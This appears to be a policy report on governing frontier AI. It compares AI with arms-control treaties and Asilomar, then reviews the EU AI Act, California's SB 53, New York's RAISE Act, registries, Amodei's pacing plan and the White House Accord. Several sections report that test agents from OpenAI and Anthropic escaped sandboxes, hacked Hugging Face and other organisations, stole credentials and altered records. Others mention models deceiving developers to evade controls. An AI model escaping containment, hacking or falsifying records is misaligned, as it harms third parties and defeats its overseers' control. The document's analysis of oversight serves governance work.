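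The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates civilian industry by sorting chemicals into three lists. The strictest controls apply to substances such as sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. The second list covers chemicals with some civilian uses, such as an ink ingredient that can also be turned into mustard gas. The loosest controls apply to chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. In the years before the pandemic, inspectors visited civilian plants about 240 times a year.

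Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated such a large declared stock of weapons of mass destruction.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Chlorine is not on the convention's three lists of controlled chemicals because industry and waterworks use so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The British government says Russian agents used a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury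 the following year, which Russia denies.

Members can also demand challenge inspections, which are the model for those in MIRI's draft treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* lists this power among the reasons for the convention's effectiveness, but no member used it for more than 25 years, even against Syria. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but the visible successes came from routine inspections of sites that governments had themselves declared.

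### The Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that worried the group most. Nobody could enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

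About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with graded safeguards. Researchers could do low-risk experiments in an ordinary laboratory with basic precautions. Riskier work required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these safeguards into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. Local committees checked compliance, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. The feared accidents did not happen, and within three years the NIH began to relax the rules.

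At least one breach of the NIH guidelines is well known. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing a rival group to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. The team said it destroyed the results and repeated the experiment with approved material. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though most said they would.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference is good evidence that scientists can pause research before anyone is harmed. But it lasted only about seven months and affected a small community that depended largely on public grants. The organisers also kept weapons off the conference agenda, and Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme.

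### What separated success from failure

The biological and chemical weapons conventions contain similar promises, but the chemical convention has inspectors and a better record. This is a reason to value detection, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspections, because the chemical convention took effect after the Cold War, when the two largest owners of chemical weapons had already agreed to get rid of most of them.

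Countries agreed to give up poison gas partly because they had substitutes. Gas drifts with the wind and does little to soldiers with masks, and a rich army can usually do more with ordinary explosives. Syria's government was short of soldiers and fighting for its survival, so it had more use for gas. Nuclear weapons have no full substitute, and South Africa is the only country to have given up bombs it built itself.

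The stigma against germ weapons kept governments from boasting about them and made it damaging to be caught with them. But the Soviet Union responded to the ban on these weapons by hiding its programme, so stigma may achieve little when nobody can inspect the laboratories.

Nuclear controls also benefited from a small number of suppliers. Making bomb material takes large, unusual plants, and since the 1970s the main exporters have coordinated their sales of the necessary equipment. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded these controls and sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Biology has no comparable bottleneck, because many thousands of laboratories have the basic equipment.

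Separating civilian from military use is easiest when inspectors can measure the difference. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, while bombs usually need about 90 percent, so inspectors have reason to question anything well above 5 percent. Bacteria in a fermenter are harder to judge because the only difference may be what the owner plans to do with them.

Political scientists who compare arms-control agreements add that a technology is harder to control when it is widely used. Inspectors who examine something used throughout the economy and the armed forces will learn many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Civilian and military nuclear work look alike, but both take place at a limited number of sites, so governments can tolerate close inspection. Almost no arms-control agreements cover technologies that are widespread and have civilian and military versions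 that are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons.

### How AI compares

*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with the three older kinds of weapon on eight dimensions. The ratings are one author's judgement, not measurements.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Motives | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
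| Separating civilian use | Difficult | Difficult, but enrichment is partly visible | Impossible |
| Verification | Inspectors for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials are observable | Software is hard to observe, large computing sites less so |
| Reputation | Taboo | Both stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying and use |
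| Time to agree on controls | Decades | Decades | Possibly shorter |

AI does worse than the other technologies on most rows. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes the overlap between civilian and military uses as the biggest obstacle, because limits on military AI would also hold back the economy. In the 1940s, by contrast, nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth commercially, and governments paid for nearly all the research. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that the value of more nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

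Accounting for material, the method that works best for nuclear material, is undermined by how easily software can be copied. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a plant 8 kilograms short, but copying a model leaves nothing missing from the accounts. Inspectors could keep accounts of chips, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to weaken controls of that kind in the long run.

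Prestige currently discourages restraint as well. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note, and no modern leader would say that about nerve gas. This could change, but governments came to see the dangers of gas and atomic bombs partly because both had killed thousands of people. AI has had no comparable disaster, so a campaign for a ban would have to succeed without one.

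The last row of the table seems too pessimistic about precedent. It shows the decades between the first large-scale use of chemical and nuclear weapons and the main treaties, but earlier agreement is possible. Governments banned germ warfare in 1925, before any country had used modern germ weapons on a large scale, and the Asilomar conference took place within about three years of the first experiments in joining DNA. The 1925 ban, however, had no inspectors and covered only use.

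AI may in some respects be easier to control than the table suggests. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres are as hard to hide as uranium plants. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the nuclear and chemical treaties in their proposal to control computing power. But Groves's mistake about Soviet uranium is a reason not to rely on such a bottleneck for too long.

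A ban on superintelligence would also not require anyone to give up a system they already had. Baruch asked the United States to give up its existing weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to make exceptions for five countries. Governments might also fear superintelligence more than a bomb, because they might lose control of it. Relations between the great powers may also help a little. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946, and that their interests are less completely opposed.

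*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that inspectors would face many of the same difficulties with AI as with nuclear weapons, such as protecting secrets and counting civilian equipment across a whole country. It concluded that governments were less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI because they gave its dangers a low priority, though this could change as the risks became more pressing.

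Rendall and colleagues warn that proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan, but they think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if those proposals fail. The nuclear record suggests that such cooperation has limits. Hatz describes a study by Ding, which found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety techniques took a lot of trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

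The best precedent therefore depends on what a treaty tries to control. MIRI's limits on chips and large training runs resemble nuclear safeguards, because inspectors can count equipment and visit large sites. Its ban on research into better algorithms is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because the forbidden work needs little equipment and looks much like permitted work. If a government broke the research ban, other countries might again wait years before a defector told them.

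## Disclosure and incident reporting by law: the EU, California and New York

Governments can require developers to report on their own work instead of searching for forbidden research. The EU, California and New York have passed such laws for frontier models. Companies may build what they like, but they must document it, assess the risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties are hard law, although the American fines are small.

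### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. Article 51, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This total includes all training, so a hypothetical model with a main run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the threshold.

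A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities despite being above the threshold, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the extra duties, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. Publishing a model's weights does not remove these duties, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

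Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Officials can therefore learn about a model while it is still in training. Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, adds four continuing duties. The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The developer does not need anyone's approval to train or release the model.

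### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many days "undue delay" allows or exactly how to run a risk assessment. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that supplies many of these details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Code is soft law, so signing it is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which is hard law. Developers who don't sign must prove compliance in some other way.

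Signatories write a framework explaining how they will judge and reduce systemic risks, then apply it to each model. Before releasing a model, they must report its characteristics, risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). Under the Code, the first report on an incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

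The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that refuse to sign still have all their duties under the Act.

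### What the Commission can do

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Until then, it needed companies' consent to examine their models. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reports. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic had earlier turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about the model's hacking abilities, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

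Officials still prefer to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues". As a next step, the Commission can use its formal powers to demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, who may get access to the source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of 60 independent scientists.

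Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. Article 101 sets the maximum fine for refusing at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer for blocking an evaluation or giving misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be safe. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

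The power to withdraw a model is a form of hard control, but it covers only the European market. A company could keep training the same model in California and selling it elsewhere. The Commission may also hesitate to use its strongest powers against American companies. The Next Web notes that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

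### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents involving Anthropic gave the Commission an early test of these powers. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials said on July 31 that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. By early September, the Commission had sent its first known formal requests for information to selected developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

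In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had voluntarily provided some documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

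Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission wants to know, among other things, whether the agents broke into any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing both companies' replies.

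### The research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened. Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. There is therefore a strong case that the exemption covers OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release.

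The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, its tests came after release. Other parts of the Act also cover development. Under Article 55, companies must address risks that may stem from a model's development. Under Recital 115, in the European Commission's edition, they should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves.

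Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a way of gathering data on how an AI system performs its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That seems to describe a planned trial rather than the agents' escape, even though they reached real systems. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed an update to cover models still in testing.

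Apollo Research, a safety lab, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company puts a system to use, even if only its own staff use it. On this reading, the Act could exempt a hacking test before deployment but might still cover an agent that writes a company's code every day. This distinction could matter more than the July incidents, because much of the AI that speeds up AI research runs inside the companies. However, the Act separately exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research, and a company might try to use that exemption for such agents.

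### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The main duties apply to developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model might do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

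Companies write their own frameworks and can change them, but they must publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details. Companies send California's Office of Emergency Services separate, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so SB 53 clearly covers some activity that the EU's exemption might leave out.

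Developers must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law protects employees who warn the authorities about a substantial danger, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise warnings internally and update them monthly on the company's response. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

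The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A fine of that size would not deter a large company with much to hide. If the company stood to gain $300 million by concealing a problem, it would still come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught and paid the maximum fine 100 times. The damage to its reputation might well cost more than the fines.

### New York's RAISE Act

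In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was tougher than California's law. As passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to California's. The agreed version dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

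The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and requires them to publish a safety framework. But they must report a serious incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees depend on the state's general labour law.

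### Federal attempts to override the states

AI companies say a patchwork of state laws is costly to follow. States had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills by mid-2025, according to *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), although many dealt with other matters, such as biased algorithms. That year, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

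President Trump also moved against state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws.

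An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so companies have to follow SB 53, and RAISE once it takes effect, unless Congress overrides these laws or a court blocks them. Congress could use the proposed federal testing bills to override them. A single national rule would save companies some duplicated work, and SB 53 already lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are about as strict or stricter. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove the main American rules that make frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report a loss of control.

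### One incident under three laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, a large developer learns that agents running on its released model have escaped its control and wrecked part of a city's power grid. A hospital patient has died as a result. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and its model exceeds all three compute thresholds.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the authorities may do |
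|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | March 3 for the damage to the grid; March 11 for the death | Demand information, evaluate the model, seek its withdrawal, fine the company |
| California's SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services | March 16; March 2 to a suitable authority if people are still in imminent danger | Share the report with other officials; sue over breaches of the law |
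| New York's RAISE Act | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on March 4 | Use the report in its oversight work; sue over breaches of the law |

The two American laws punish a company for failing to report, for false statements, or for breaking its own published framework, but neither allows officials to take the model off the market. The public may also learn little, because California keeps incident reports out of its public records and from 2027 will publish only an anonymous annual summary. The EU also protects companies' secrets. These laws therefore provide traceability mainly to officials, and outsiders must rely on what those officials choose to release.

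The July 2026 attack would have been harder to classify. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a serious incident under the EU's Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of some internal datasets and credentials does not obviously qualify. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which must be reported within five days. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face by July 20, so a report would have been due around July 25, unless the research exemption applied.

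In California, most kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count. That exclusion would not cover the OpenAI agents that altered records, because they were being tested for hacking, but the company could still have argued that their actions did not raise the risk of catastrophe. A break-in by an AI at another company might therefore not be reportable in OpenAI's home state.

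### Registering models and agents first

Hadfield, a scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments should build a way to track AI development before deciding what to require of developers. They need to know which frontier models exist and what their developers have learned about them, but companies keep much of this secret. Leading scientists also disagree about how dangerous the models are. Governments could create a registry before that dispute is resolved, and it would give officials some evidence for judging it.

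Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in July 2023 that developers be required to register their most advanced models with a country's government before deploying them there. Developers would disclose the computing power, data and number of parameters used, the tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The information would go only to the government. Developers would not have to pass any test, but would face penalties for incomplete or fraudulent entries.

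Commercial customers would help enforce the rule, because they would have to check that a model was registered before buying access, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. A foreign developer that wanted customers in the country would therefore have to register too. If officials learned of a serious danger, they could suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it. This "off-switch" makes the proposal more binding than the word "registration" suggests. Someone would still have to decide which dangers justified a suspension.

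Hadfield proposes a public registry linking each AI agent to a responsible person or business. A person harmed by a company can look up its registered address and sue it there, but if an agent signs contracts or hires people over several days with little supervision, the other parties may not know whom to sue. Governments might later decide that some agents should own assets and answer lawsuits themselves, as corporations do, but the registry would be useful either way.

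When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. A registry might not have helped, because agents that break out of a sandbox and use stolen credentials are unlikely to present their registration. A registry of deployed models would also have missed the research model behind most of the attack. A registry would probably work better in ordinary commerce, where a supplier can refuse to deal with an agent that has no identification.

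Suspensions are also harder to enforce for open-weight models. A customer who uses a model over the internet could check its registration every time, but a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running it. Hadfield leaves open whether internal use should require a check, and notes that open-weight models were much smaller than GPT-4. But size has become a less reliable guide to capability, since DeepSeek-V3 was close to the state of the art in 2025 despite its modest training compute.

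The EU already requires notification within two weeks, which is part of what Hadfield wants. China registers algorithms and chatbots, but Hadfield found no registration system specifically for AI in the United States. California's SB 53 requires public documents but does not require customers to check anything.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

The clearest evidence that disclosure can change behaviour comes from July 2026. Anthropic searched its test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found Claude's break-ins. It might not have looked so carefully or so soon otherwise. But OpenAI went public within about two days of identifying its agents, so this is better evidence for disclosure than for reporting deadlines.

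The EU's binding powers have had some effect of their own. The AI Office could insist on more information when it found the voluntary documents insufficient, and both companies replied. The approach of August 2 may also have encouraged Anthropic to share Mythos in June, although months of public pressure could explain that too. The American laws have had less time to produce results, since SB 53 is less than a year old and RAISE has not yet taken effect.

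Critics object that such laws mainly produce paperwork. Companies under SB 53 write the promises that the state then enforces, which gives them a reason to promise little. Hadfield sees a "democratic deficit" in this kind of regulation, because private companies and industry bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators also have little established science for judging whether a company's tests are good enough. Public frameworks do let employees, investors and rivals compare what companies promise, and companies can be fined for false statements about catastrophic risk. But a company that honestly reports a serious danger can still release its model in California.

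The offices may also have too few staff to use the information they receive. In June 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Such work can be demanding, as the outside investigators of the July attack found. The AI Office can bring in independent experts, but its staff still have to decide what to ask them. California's reports go to an office that mainly handles earthquakes, wildfires and other disasters.

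Incident reports also arrive after the harm, and the deadline starts only when the company knows what has happened. In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reaching the internet, but the company's leaders did not recognise the danger, so a two-day deadline would have achieved little. The EU's risk assessments and pre-release reports are meant to catch problems earlier, though they may help little with a model the company never plans to release.

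One remedy would be to collect near misses as well as accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries for lessons on designing such systems. American aviation has had a confidential channel for near misses since 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report directly to the regulator that can punish them. The Commission has similarly tried to reassure AI companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

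A near-miss channel would have covered the sighting in May, but it could also overwhelm the people reading the reports. Anthropic's monitors flag 100,000 transcripts each week. If one in a thousand counted as a near miss, Anthropic alone would send 100 reports a week to an office with about 40 people working on safety.

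## The 2026 plan to slow frontier development: embedded evaluators and speed limits

Reporting laws depend on companies noticing their own problems. An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and records, who can look for problems without waiting for a report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed the idea of a slowdown in January 2026, but in September he published a plan for slowing frontier development that put such evaluators first.

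### From "untenable" to a plan

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if companies in every democracy stopped, because AI was worth so much to them and nobody could enforce an agreement. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the essay, published on January 26, also warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly.

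By June, Amodei was worried that politics moved too slowly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier", and Amodei adopted the phrase in September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind, both more recent than the January essay. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents with greater capabilities but no worse motives could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars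 of damage. This is his personal forecast, and others who have studied the incident may well put the date later.

He still thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate. This is a good argument for slowing down late rather than early, but it has the drawback Collingridge described, because the evidence that makes a slowdown useful arrives when less time is left to arrange one.

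### The three steps

Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and the finished models themselves. He borrowed the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

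Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei concedes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. The steps do not have to happen strictly in that order, and he expects some to be much harder than others.

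International agreements on AI would differ in how much verification they need. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the steps the White House has already taken to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline needs almost no verification. Shared testing standards would need some, because each government would want to know that the other's companies had run the tests. A joint limit on the pace of development would need the most, because each side would have to know how quickly the other's companies were improving unreleased models, which is much harder to see than a data centre. Some campaigners want governments to go straight to such a limit. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

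### How much time a slower pace could buy

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. He stresses that progress "will still seem fast".

Gaining a year or two would require large cuts in speed. If developers working at full speed are 12 months from a critical level, working at half speed would gain one year and working at a third of full speed would gain two. If they are only six months away, a third of full speed would gain one year and a fifth would gain two. These cuts are perhaps less drastic than they sound. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, so half speed would roughly restore the earlier rate, which few people complained was slow at the time.

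A rival that does not slow down sets a limit on this. If the leader has a lead of L months and cuts its pace to a fraction f of full speed, while the rival continues at full speed, the rival draws level after

L ÷ (1 − f) months.

If a developer with a six-month lead slows to half speed, a rival at full speed catches up in 12 months. The leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains six months for safety work. At three-quarters speed, the rival takes 24 months to catch up and the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress, so the gain is again six months. The time gained equals the original lead, however much the leader slows.

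If MIRI is right that the American lead is about six months, the democracies cannot gain a year or two on their own before China catches up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but with a lead that short, this is true only if Chinese developers slow down too. They might do so by agreement, or because they lack chips, which is one reason he wants to keep export controls. His January objection about authoritarian states therefore still applies to the second step of his plan, although gaining six months might be worthwhile.

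### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that the accord's title uses "super intelligence" in Trump's sense, to mean AI in general.

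Its text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
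- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them

Because the Accord mentions training, it plainly covers tests like the one in July, which the EU's research exemption may keep outside the AI Act. Mascellino notes that the wording on hacking followed disclosures from three of the signatories. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

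None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The Accord has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. On the three scales political scientists use for international rules (obligation, precision and delegation), it scores low on obligation and was at first vague about what companies had to do and when. It gives outsiders a role, but each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board.

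The companies added dates in early December, after meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
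| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Anyone can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which is an improvement. But the promises remain voluntary and, as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. (The December list names SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September one has xAI.)

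Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both described the Accord as a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. Trump defended self-policing by saying that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into" them. He is right that a regulator starting from nothing would struggle, but METR's staff have since shown that outsiders can learn a good deal if a company lets them in.

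### Reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic carried out its commitment in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) set different terms and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the Accord |
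|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Enough to assess the company's controls |
| Who receives the findings | METR can publish | Each assessor can publish | A committee of the company's board |
| Company's power over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information; can request a delay | The Accord gives the auditor no right to publish |

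METR's six staff have more access at Anthropic and broader rights to publish than the company's other evaluators. Readers of another evaluator's report should therefore check what that evaluator was allowed to say.

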